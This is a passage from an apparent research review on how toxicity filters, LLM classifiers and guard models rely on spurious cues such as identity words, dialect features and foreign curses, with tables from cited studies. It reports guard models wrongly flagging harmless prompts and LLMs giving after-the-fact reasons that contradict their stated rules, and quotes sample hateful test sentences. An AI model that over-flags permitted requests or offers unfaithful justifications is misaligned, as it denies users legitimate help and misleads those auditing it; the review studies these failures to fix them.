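*Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* calls the "mosques" problem indirect bias, which is reliance on words that tend to accompany an identity. Direct bias is reliance on the identity term itself. The paper's example is a sentence denying that bombers are always followers of the "quran". A classifier trained not to react to "Muslim" could still flag this sentence because of "quran". Neither an attribution score for "Muslim" nor a test that swaps "Muslim" for another term can reveal the problem, because "Muslim" isn't in the sentence.

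The method for detecting indirect bias needs no list of such words. It trains a second BERT network, the helper, to predict the protected attribute, such as whether a comment is about men or women. It then compares the words to which the two networks pay most attention. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top *k* per cent of words in a text for the filter and the helper, their overlap is

$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

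The final score is the area under the curve of $J_k$ as *k* goes from 0 to 100%, averaged over the texts. (As printed, the formula for a word's attention adds up the weights that the word gives out. These always sum to 1 in each head, so every word would score the same. The method presumably adds up the weights that the word receives.)

The researchers applied this to 21,000 of the forum comments, all about men or women.

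| Training | Accuracy | Gap in share flagged (points) | Overlap with helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.843 | 19.2 | 0.740 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.792 | 3.0 | 0.712 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlap | 0.761 | 3.3 | 0.590 |

After adversarial debiasing, the filter flagged comments about men and comments about women at nearly the same rate. But the debiasing hardly changed the overlap between the words the filter attended to and those attended to by a network that predicts gender, so a filter can flag both groups equally often while the two models still attend to much the same words.

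The overlap scores probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers treat 0.5 as the absence of indirect bias, but two unrelated rankings would have an average overlap of about *k*/(2 − *k*), with *k* as a fraction, which gives an area of 0.39. Some of the overlap above 0.39 may be unrelated to gender, because both networks started from the same pre-trained BERT and may attend heavily to the same separators and punctuation. The measure also depends on attention, which can miss cues the network uses. Replacing "quran" with "bible" in harmless sentences would be a more direct test.

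Kennedy and colleagues' ranking is better evidence of indirect reliance because it comes from removing words and rerunning the classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues' concept tests showed that positive wording around a group's name doesn't necessarily offset the effect of the name itself.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Filters can also miss hatred of one group that they would catch if it were aimed at another. Researchers can measure this with HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 English test cases. It contains 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, that appear in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

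In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song used HateCheck in September 2026 to test four large language models that they had prompted to label text as hateful or not. For a group *g*, they calculated the excess error

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \Bigl( e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{h \neq g} e_{th} \Bigr)$$

where $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches it for the other six groups, that template adds 1 to the sum. If it misses the sentence for every group, the template adds nothing.

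The first column below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and the accuracy on harmless texts. The second column gives the share of hateful templates for which the classification depended on the group.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Verdict depends on group | Excess misses, women (points) | Same, with a definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
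| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | – |

MiniMax treated the groups most alike despite having the lowest balanced accuracy. DeepSeek had the highest, but it still missed noticeably more hate against women. HateCheck reported the same weakness in fine-tuned BERT classifiers in 2021.

Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A threat against "that woman" is easier to read as a personal quarrel than the same threat against "that trans person". But this doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

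Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics but leaves out immigration status. The gap for women shrank by 1.5 points for Hy4 and 1.8 for DeepSeek, too little to rule out chance, and most of it remained in both models. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The false positives had a different cause. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates shared by all groups, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. Most of the raw gap came from slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people. Flagging them harms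 the people who use them, but it doesn't show that GLM relies on the words "Black people".

### Reasons that come after the verdict

The prompt also asked each model for a brief reason. When Hy4 missed "I have so much disdain for these women", its reason was personal dislike. For the same sentence about trans people, its reason was disdain for a group with a protected characteristic. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for at least one other group, and in 9 of the 16 such templates for DeepSeek.

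Such a contrast shows that a model does not apply its stated rule consistently, whichever verdict is correct. If disdain for "these women" is only personal, so is disdain for "these trans people". But the contrast doesn't show that the personal reading caused the verdict. The prompt listed the label first and the reason last, so a model that followed this order gave its verdict before writing the reason. A reason written after "not hateful" also has to fit that verdict, and "this is personal" is an obvious choice.

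Other verdicts suggest that the models don't follow the stated rule. All four flagged 24 texts that HateCheck counts as harmless because they attack individuals or other unprotected targets, including "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed". Yet GLM did not flag "I really am just going to murder that woman", describing it as hyperbole aimed at an individual. If GLM exempted attacks on individuals, it should not have flagged the other two texts.

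Hy4's results for immigrants are a partial exception. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had caught before, and the reason in its output was that the definition did not include immigrants. That reason matches what the researchers had changed, so there is evidence for it beyond the model's own explanation.

The counts are approximate because a program sorted the reasons by searching for set phrases. One of its patterns for personal attacks includes "toward a woman" but no equivalent for the other groups, which could have inflated the contrast. All four models also come from Chinese companies, so the gaps may differ in models from elsewhere.

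This study examined only what the models wrote, so it shows that changing the group changes the verdict, but not which internal features are responsible.

### Guard models and alarming words

MiniMax was consistent across groups, but it wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it, sometimes even when its stated reason identified the words as a quotation. Guard models, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, have the same problem with harmless requests that contain alarming words.

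In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into a language model's input. They used about 113 prompts for each number of trigger words. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each guard wrongly flagged, and the percentage it flagged in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". It also gives each guard's average F1 score on six ordinary benchmarks. For guards that come in several sizes, the last two columns refer to the largest version.

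| Guard model | 1 trigger | 2 triggers | 3 triggers | PHTest | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77 | 5.31 | 10.62 | 26.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0.88 | 3.54 | 19.8 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 23.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.65 | 6.8 | 75.8 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 19.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 5.2 | 78.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 35.7 |
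| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.1 | 84.9 |

Granite's increase from 2 flagged prompts to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance. The other guards' increases involve four prompts or fewer. Even a guard that flagged none of 113 prompts could have a true error rate of up to about 3%. A guard can also achieve a low error rate by flagging very little, as ShieldGemma's low F1 score shows.

NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard made few mistakes on NotInject but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the PHTest prompts. A guard that allows harmless prompts containing words associated with one kind of attack may therefore still flag harmless prompts containing words like "kill".

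Both tests count errors without showing their cause. The prompts with three triggers may differ from those with one in more than the number of triggers. Deleting the trigger words from the 12 prompts that Granite flagged, or replacing them with ordinary words, would show whether those words caused the errors.

In one controlled comparison, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and instructed the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 20.8 for Llama Guard 3. The responses were identical both times, so these guards relied on the prompt despite the instruction. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, showed almost no change.

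LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, is an attempt to avoid shortcuts by making the guard account for the whole text. Instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe", it hides parts of the text *x* and measures how well it can fill them in under each label:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

If the two log-likelihoods are −40 and −42, the score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the text is unsafe.

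When the researchers made the same network predict the label directly, its average F1 score over five benchmarks fell from 0.83 to 0.79. However, the score hardly changed (0.888 and 0.886) on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether guards overreact to alarming words. The researchers did not report this comparison for NotInject or PHTest. The scoring method improves the guard overall, but there is little evidence that it is what prevents false alarms over individual words.

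Lek and colleagues revealed each XSTest prompt from left to right, 10% at a time, and recalculated the probability of "unsafe" at each step. In most guards, this probability often jumped to nearly 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's changed more gradually. A jump indicates a shortcut if the probability stays high after the rest of the prompt has made the request harmless. The jump alone isn't necessarily an error, because a request can become dangerous at exactly that phrase.

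A further experiment compared two ways of finding the words responsible for LLaDA-Guard's verdicts on unsafe prompts. One ranked words by the model's attention, and the other by how much its score fell when each word was masked. The model then replaced the top-ranked words, and Qwen3Guard judged whether the result was safe. With the least rewriting, 37.6% of the prompts passed when masking had chosen the words, compared with 21.3% for attention. With the most rewriting, the figures were 60.7% and 53.0%. Masking therefore identified the words that mattered better than attention did, although Qwen3Guard is also a guard model and may itself react to alarming words.

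### Training on pairs that share their vocabulary

If the word "accelerant" appears in a guard's training data only in requests about arson, it will predict harm in that data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard from Astroware AI whose training texts are meant to break this link. The developers wrote a set of rules with 2,940 subcategories, and a language model generated pairs of requests for each harmful subcategory. One request in a pair might ask how to use an accelerant to spread a fire, and the other how investigators detect accelerants after a fire.

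The harmless half keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but the request has a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or medicine. The developers call these texts paired counterfactuals. Unlike the counterfactual edits described earlier, which remove the cue and keep the label, these pairs change the label while keeping the cue, so the cue stops predicting the label.

The developers distinguish two kinds of false positive. One is a harmless request close to a forbidden topic, such as a question about defending against malware. The other is an everyday request that a guard flags because of its tone, its formatting or a stray word. The pairs address the first kind, and the developers added ordinary requests about subjects such as cooking, programming and travel to address the second. Harmless texts make up 65% of the 1.26 million training, validation and test texts.

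The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts. The best of the other guards tested, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.0 with about nine times as many parameters. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 92.1, but its false positive rate is 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another, so it is unclear whether it raises fewer false alarms than the smaller version.

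The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors against their own rules. They judged that the benchmark had mislabelled 77% of the apparent misses, such as a request for a joke about men that it had labelled harmful. But they accepted nearly all the false positives as genuine errors by the guard, attributing only 3% to wrong labels.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the pairs, because HaloGuard also differs from the other guards in its base model, its rules and its much larger set of synthetic texts. Its developers did not train a version without the pairs, whereas Dixon and colleagues' experiment with added Wikipedia passages included a control of this kind. The HaloGuard developers used XSTest as a source of training examples, and it is not among the seven benchmarks.

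*HaloGuard 1.0* reports only the guard's errors, with no attribution scores or tests on individual words. The data would allow a more direct test, because the developers kept both halves of each pair in the same split. They could count how often the guard flags the harmful half of an unseen pair and passes the harmless half. A guard that reacted only to the shared vocabulary would classify both halves the same way.

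## Dialect as a cue spread over many words

A developer can delete "accelerant" from a request, or swap "Muslim" for "Christian", because each of these cues is a single word. But a dialect shows in spelling, word choice and grammar. For example, African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans, has its own grammatical rules. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be working", and negative concord uses two or more negative words for one negation, as in "ain't nobody".

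Attribution methods handle dialect features poorly. The AAE sentence "She at the library studying" has no "is", and a method that scores the tokens in a text can't score a missing word. The word "be" does get a score, but a ranking of the whole vocabulary averages its scores across habitual and ordinary uses.

### Ten small scores and one large one

In an invented example, a harmless post contains one mild swear word and ten dialect markers, such as "finna" and "tryna". The filter's toxicity logit starts at −2.0, the swear word adds 0.9 and each marker adds 0.3.

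| Change to the post | Logit | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Remove one dialect marker | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Remove the swear word | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Remove all ten markers | −1.1 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would still flag the post if the swear word were removed, but would pass it if the dialect were removed. A heat map would highlight the swear word, whose score is three times that of any other token, and most readers would accept that word as the explanation. Occlusion would also single out the swear word.

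Adding up the scores by group reveals the problem, since the dialect markers total 3.0. The scores must be signed and sum to the change in the output, as they do with integrated gradients or SHAP. The gradient's L2 norm was the best method for finding planted tokens in BERT, but it has no sign, so its sum over ten tokens doesn't measure their joint effect. Someone also has to decide which tokens belong to the dialect.

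### When the labels share the bias

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two widely used datasets of labelled tweets, Davidson and Founta. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a topic model that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, using US census data on race and ethnicity. The model uses a tweet's words to calculate the probability that it is in AAE or in white-aligned English.

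They correlated the AAE probability with each label, then trained an LSTM with attention on each dataset. The last two columns show how often the classifier wrongly assigned the label to tweets in each dialect.

| Dataset and label | Correlation with AAE | Wrongly assigned, AAE | Wrongly assigned, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 0.42 | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, hate speech | −0.06 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
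| Founta, abusive | 0.36 | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, hateful | 0.14 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The Davidson classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). This can happen when annotators have labelled most of a group's tweets offensive. If they gave that label to 95 of 100 AAE tweets, a classifier that labelled all 100 offensive would be 95% accurate while misclassifying all of the other five.

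The Founta classifier also made the opposite error, missing problems more often in white-aligned English than in AAE. It wrongly labeled 30.5% of white-aligned tweets "none", but only 4.2% of AAE tweets.

Most of these correlations don't depend on any single word. For each word in the vocabulary, Sap and colleagues removed all the tweets containing it, and almost every correlation remained. The exception was the correlation with the Founta "hateful" label, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing two forms of a reclaimed slur. But removing one word at a time can't rule out that a group of swear words is responsible. The dialect model relies on words, so it may count a tweet as AAE partly because of the same profanity that led annotators to call it offensive.

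To test whether the labels depended on how annotators understood the dialect, the researchers collected new judgements of 1,351 tweets from three groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them, only the information about race made a significant difference.

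The second and third groups also read that certain words are usually harmless in AAE, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that guidance from the effect of knowing the dialect or race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the same text can get a different label depending on what annotators know, but not which label is right. If annotators label a test set without that knowledge and share a classifier's bias, its biased predictions will match their labels and be scored as correct.

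### Why automatic debiasing removed little

Training methods that treat biased labels as correct have little information for correcting the bias. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using RoBERTa-large on the Founta tweets. They merged the hateful and abusive labels into "toxic" and excluded spam.

One method, like the MNLI retraining in *UNMASK*, paired the network with a small model whose only input was the suspected cue, here the tweet's dialect probabilities. Other methods filtered the training data without using dialect information. The most successful filter kept the one-third of tweets that were hardest for the network to learn. The table compares these methods with relabelling. Its last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors reported their race.

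| Training | False positives on AAE tweets (%) | F1 | Black authors' tweets flagged (%) | White authors' tweets flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 | 92.3 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| With the dialect model | 16.1 | 92.3 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7 | 92.2 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7 | 92.6 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Some AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7 | 91.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 |

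Training with the dialect model made almost no difference. Filtering lowered false positives by about 3 points, but the classifier still flagged Black authors' tweets 1.8 times as often as white authors' tweets, compared with 1.7 times after ordinary training.

The filter reduced the correlation between AAE and toxicity from 0.41 to 0.29, which is still strong enough for a network to learn. A deeper problem is that a method with access only to the recorded labels can't tell a biased label from a correct one. Dialect is a spurious cue under the causal definition because translating a harmless post into standard English wouldn't change its true label, even though it might well change the label an annotator gives it.

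Zhou and colleagues relabelled AAE tweets by first having GPT-3 translate them into white-aligned English, guided by four example translations. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier classified its translation as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. The first three authors checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

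Relabelling reduced false positives to 12.7% and the ratio between Black and white authors to 1.5. Part of this reduction is expected, because changing any toxic labels on AAE tweets to harmless should make a classifier flag fewer of them. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets as harmless would be a useful control.

The test labels also remained unchanged. A harmless tweet that annotators had wrongly marked toxic can't count as a false positive, so all the false positive rates in the table may be too low. If the relabelled classifier correctly labels such a tweet harmless, that counts as an error in the F1 score, so part of the 0.7-point drop may reflect an improvement.

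### Separating swear words from grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of the dialect the classifiers respond to. They trained one BERT classifier on each of the same two datasets and applied both to 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. In about 6,000 tweets, they replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning.

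The Davidson classifier labelled 96.2% of these tweets offensive before the edits and 64.1% afterwards. The share that the Founta classifier labelled "hateful" fell from 27.9% to 5.5%, and the share it labelled "abusive" fell from 67.8% to 51.0%. Swear words therefore strongly affect the labels, but most of the tweets stayed above the threshold for "offensive" without them, like the post in the worked example.

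Some of that remainder may be due to faulty edits, since only 78% of a sample of 50 edits removed all the swearing and kept the meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swear words, but found that its size depended on how they replaced them.

To examine grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases in four classes and compared how often the Davidson classifier labeled tweets in each class offensive. It labeled 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets offensive.

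| Class | Examples | Tweets | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | "we was", "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% |
| Aspectual | "he be", "I been" | 1,211 | 27.9% |
| Preverbal | "ain't", "he done" | 1,893 | 28.7% |
| Syntactic | "ain't nobody", "he don't" | 138 | 25.4% |

None of the classes stands out, but this doesn't show that grammar is harmless. The comparison group is other AAE tweets, which have dialect features of their own, so the comparison can't reveal an effect of AAE grammar as a whole. The last class also has only 138 tweets, so its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 33%.

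### Which features trigger the bias

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) used a version of the same word list and did find differences between the classes, though in a different task. The researchers had the language model Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English. They split both versions of each tweet into an opening and a continuation, then measured the probability six language models assigned to each continuation.

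Let *A* and *S* be the AAE and standard openings, and *a* and *s* the continuations. The preference score for one tweet is

$$\text{LP} = \bigl[\log P(s \mid S) - \log P(a \mid S)\bigr] - \bigl[\log P(a \mid A) - \log P(s \mid A)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the preference for standard English after a standard opening, and the second is the preference for AAE after an AAE opening. If the four log-probabilities are −20, −50, −35 and −30, in the order of the formula, the brackets are 30 and −5 and the score is 35. The researchers averaged the score over the tweets containing each class of feature. In all six models, the average was positive for every class and highest for the syntactic class, especially negative concord.

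The score partly measures how low a probability a model gives AAE wording in general, so a model can score high and still tend to continue AAE with AAE. If the third log-probability in the example were −28, the AAE continuation would be the more probable one after an AAE opening, but the score would still be 28. Gemma 3 had the highest average score of the six models, yet when forced to choose, it continued an AAE opening with AAE 63% of the time.

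A developer could adapt the method to a filter by scoring both versions of each post, taking the difference in the toxicity logit, and averaging it separately for posts with each feature. The averages would show which features to investigate, even when every individual token has a small attribution score.

The study grouped tweets by the features they contained and did not edit the features one at a time, so a difference between groups would not show that a feature caused it. Tweets with negative concord may be longer or angrier, or may contain more of the other dialect features. A more direct test would compare "I ain't bothering nobody" with "I ain't bothering anybody", which changes only the negative concord. The July study reports no results on toxicity, and the tweets with syntactic features that Harris and colleagues tested were, if anything, labelled offensive slightly less often than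 the rest.

The same six models also labelled the tweets' sentiment, which is closer to what a filter does. The researchers had Gemini translate each standard version back into AAE. For each model, they kept only the tweets whose back-translation native speakers had found natural and whose two AAE versions received the same label. The standard version of these tweets still received a different label in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rates, but both also often labelled two AAE versions of a tweet differently, so part of their disagreement is probably general instability.

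### Evidence from newer tests

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, compared toxicity scores for tweets in AAE and in standard American English, using toxic-bert, a public BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. The average score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the standard American English tweets. Ghimire reports the ratio as 1.8, and as 8.8 for the "identity hate" score.

Each of the two groups contained 10,000 tweets for which Blodgett and colleagues' model gave the dialect a probability above 80%. The two sets of tweets came from different people, and Ghimire did not match them for topic, profanity or meaning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the classifier penalizes people for saying the same thing in another dialect. Ghimire also wrote matched pairs, such as "She is at the library studying" and the same sentence without "is", but used them as examples in a teaching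 tool and reported no overall result for them.

Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless when calculating false positive rates. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for much of the average, and some of those may have been abusive. Based on these figures, a platform using toxic-bert would probably flag AAE tweets more often, whatever the reason.

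Asking a language model whether dialect influenced its judgement is unreliable. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) had models rate how much a text's dialect wording affected its toxicity. The ratings indicated an effect less often for standard varieties than for other dialects, but still did so about 60% of the time for varieties such as Standard English and Finnish, which should contain almost no dialect wording.

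The most recent review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), argues that filters both wrongly flag dialect and miss harm because they judge the form of a message and not what it does. The researchers point out that AAE is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. They also warn that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect can leave its speakers less protected from abuse.

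Their evidence on AAE dates from 2019 to 2022, but they also ran five open filters on HateCheck. Its harmless texts resemble hate speech on the surface, for instance because they quote it or mention an identity group, and its hateful texts contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. These are the English results.

| Filter | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
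| Multilingual toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

Even the best of these filters wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless texts, so dialect is plausibly still a problem. But the test did not compare AAE with other English, and the three guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors also have ties to Tuteliq, which sells detection systems based on the behavioural approach they recommend.

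### Translation as a counterfactual edit

One could test a current filter directly by giving it the same posts in two dialects. Dialect translation is a counterfactual edit only if the meaning stays the same and both versions sound like something a person would write. Because translation changes many words at once, this test measures the total effect of the dialect but doesn't show which words cause it.

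Translating a tweet into standard English can remove profanity along with the dialect. In one tweet that Zhou and colleagues translated, GPT-3 correctly changed "fuck with this" to "like this", but this removed a word that affects toxicity filters in any dialect. In the July study, Gemini likewise turned a disguised "bullshit" into "nonsense". If a filter gives the translation a lower score, the cause could be the missing swear word, the missing dialect grammar or both. Comparing the original with a version that uses standard grammar but keeps the profanity, where possible, would help separate the two effects.

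A translator's style can also affect the score. A developer could control for this, as *RATE* does with double rewriting, by comparing two texts that Gemini wrote: the standard version and the back-translation from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. However, this control depends on how well Gemini writes AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier research which found that African American Language makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove it.

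Haq and Saldías took a more artificial approach in their study of refusals by language models. They rewrote one line of instructions in AAE with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic guides, but did not have native speakers write it. Their AAE prompt opens with "Yo" and asks for help, while the plain control only requests a one-sentence response. The models almost never refused the dialect prompts, but the friendlier tone could have contributed. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that their results concern dialect signals, not natural speech.

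Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the July study's translations and all gave the same answer about meaning 91.3% of the time. That figure isn't the share they judged equal in meaning, because it also counts any translations that they agreed had changed the meaning. The automatic similarity score of 0.95 measures how close the original tweet is to the back-translation, so it checks the standard version only indirectly.

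Who does the checking also matters. The three native speakers belonged to the research team, and none represented the South, a gap the researchers want to fill. The speakers did not see the models' outputs, which reduces the risk of bias. Zhou and colleagues checked the labels themselves but recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or validate the test cases, because translated text doesn't match how people speak.

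The July annotators also answered whether a tweet contained wording that looks toxic but has a harmless meaning, but the study does not report their answers. Tweets that native speakers marked this way would be especially useful for auditing a filter, because they would provide harmless AAE texts whose labels don't depend on annotators unfamiliar with the dialect.

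## What changes when the classifier works in several languages

Many filters now cover a dozen or more languages, often after training mostly on English. A word can signal hatred in one language but not in another, so the classifier can make mistakes that it doesn't make in English. A diagnostic can also be less faithful in some languages than in others, so a developer may misread the classifier even in a language where it works as it does in English.

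### Curses that a classifier read as hatred of women

Because labelled hate speech is scarce outside English, developers often use zero-shot transfer, fine-tuning a multilingual network on one language and applying it to others. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) tested this with multilingual BERT (mBERT), a version of BERT pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Annotators had used consistent definitions to label the English, Italian and Spanish posts for hatred of women or of immigrants. The table gives the results for hatred of women as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

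| Training language | Tested on Italian | Tested on English | Tested on Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.808 | 0.545 | 0.463 |
| English | 0.449 | 0.559 | 0.546 |
| Spanish | 0.337 | 0.558 | 0.839 |
| English and Spanish | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.873 |
| English and Italian | 0.798 | 0.469 | 0.603 |

Transfer worked much better for hatred of immigrants, where a classifier trained on Spanish scored 0.683 on Italian posts, not far below the 0.777 of one trained on Italian. A general weakness in Italian therefore can't explain the failure on hatred of women.

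Much of the failure came from a few everyday curses. Italians use "porca puttana" (literally "pig" and "slut") to express general annoyance, and Spanish speakers use "puta" in a similar way. Of the 1,000 Italian test tweets, 294 contained such a curse. The zero-shot classifier labelled 9 of these correctly, and the Italian-trained classifier labelled 291 correctly. In Spanish, 627 of the 799 test tweets contained "puta". The zero-shot classifier labelled 365 of these correctly, and the Spanish-trained classifier labelled 514 correctly.

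Nozza used sampling and occlusion, the method Kennedy and colleagues applied to identity terms, to score the words in a harmless tweet asking how the hell someone can break a washing machine. The Italian phrase "porca puttana" pushed the classifier trained on English and Spanish towards predicting misogyny, but pushed the Italian-trained classifier strongly away from it. One tweet is weak evidence on its own, but the error counts support the same interpretation.

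The Italian-trained classifier may have learned a shortcut of its own. All 276 test tweets containing "porca puttana" were harmless, so a classifier could label them all correctly by treating the phrase as a sign that a tweet is harmless. Such a classifier would miss a misogynous tweet containing the phrase, but the test set has none, so it can't measure this error. An Italian misogyny classifier also scored close to chance on subgroup AUC with or without EAR, so training in the right language doesn't guarantee a usable classifier.

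Removing the curses from the data raised the score from 0.337 to 0.627 for transfer from Spanish to Italian, and from 0.449 to 0.662 for transfer from English to Italian. Nozza describes filtering only the training data. But English training tweets are unlikely to have contained many Italian curses, so the second gain suggests that these were removed from the test tweets too.

A small amount of Italian data helped nearly as much. Adding 1% of the Italian training set, about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data raised the score on Italian from 0.440 to 0.660, averaged over ten random samples. If curses were as common in the training set as in the test set, about seven of those tweets contained one. Using a stronger pre-trained network did not remove the need for such examples. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, scored 0.806 on Italian when trained on Italian but 0.604 when trained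 on English.

English training data can contain its own spurious cues. In detecting hatred of immigrants, the English-trained classifier scored only 0.368 on English posts, while the Italian-trained one scored 0.635 on the same posts. Nozza traced this to hashtags such as "#SendThemBack", which the corpus builders had used to collect the tweets. Retraining without the hashtags raised the English-trained classifier's score to 0.438. The Italian training data didn't contain those hashtags, so the Italian-trained classifier could not learn them.

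### Newer filters and text that mixes languages

Developers still rely on transfer between languages. *CREST* (2025) translated safety data into 13 widely used languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on the result to build a guard intended to cover 100 languages. Translation adds vocabulary, but it is unlikely to reproduce the way native speakers curse, because English speakers wrote the original sentences.

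An average over languages can hide poor performance in one of them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a guard for language-model responses on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Since about one response in six was harmful, it missed roughly 13 in English and 63 in Hindi. Hindi alone accounted for more than a sixth of the 360 misses across all the languages. Such tests, including the comparison of 11 guards in *BabelSafe* (2026), count errors but don't identify the words that caused them.

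A paired test comes closer to identifying them. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) fine-tuned mBERT on English hate speech and tested it on 3,017 posts, each in English, in Tamil and in a mixture of the two in which Tamil words can appear in Latin letters. Using thresholds tuned on English, the system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

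| Version | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil–English mixture | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

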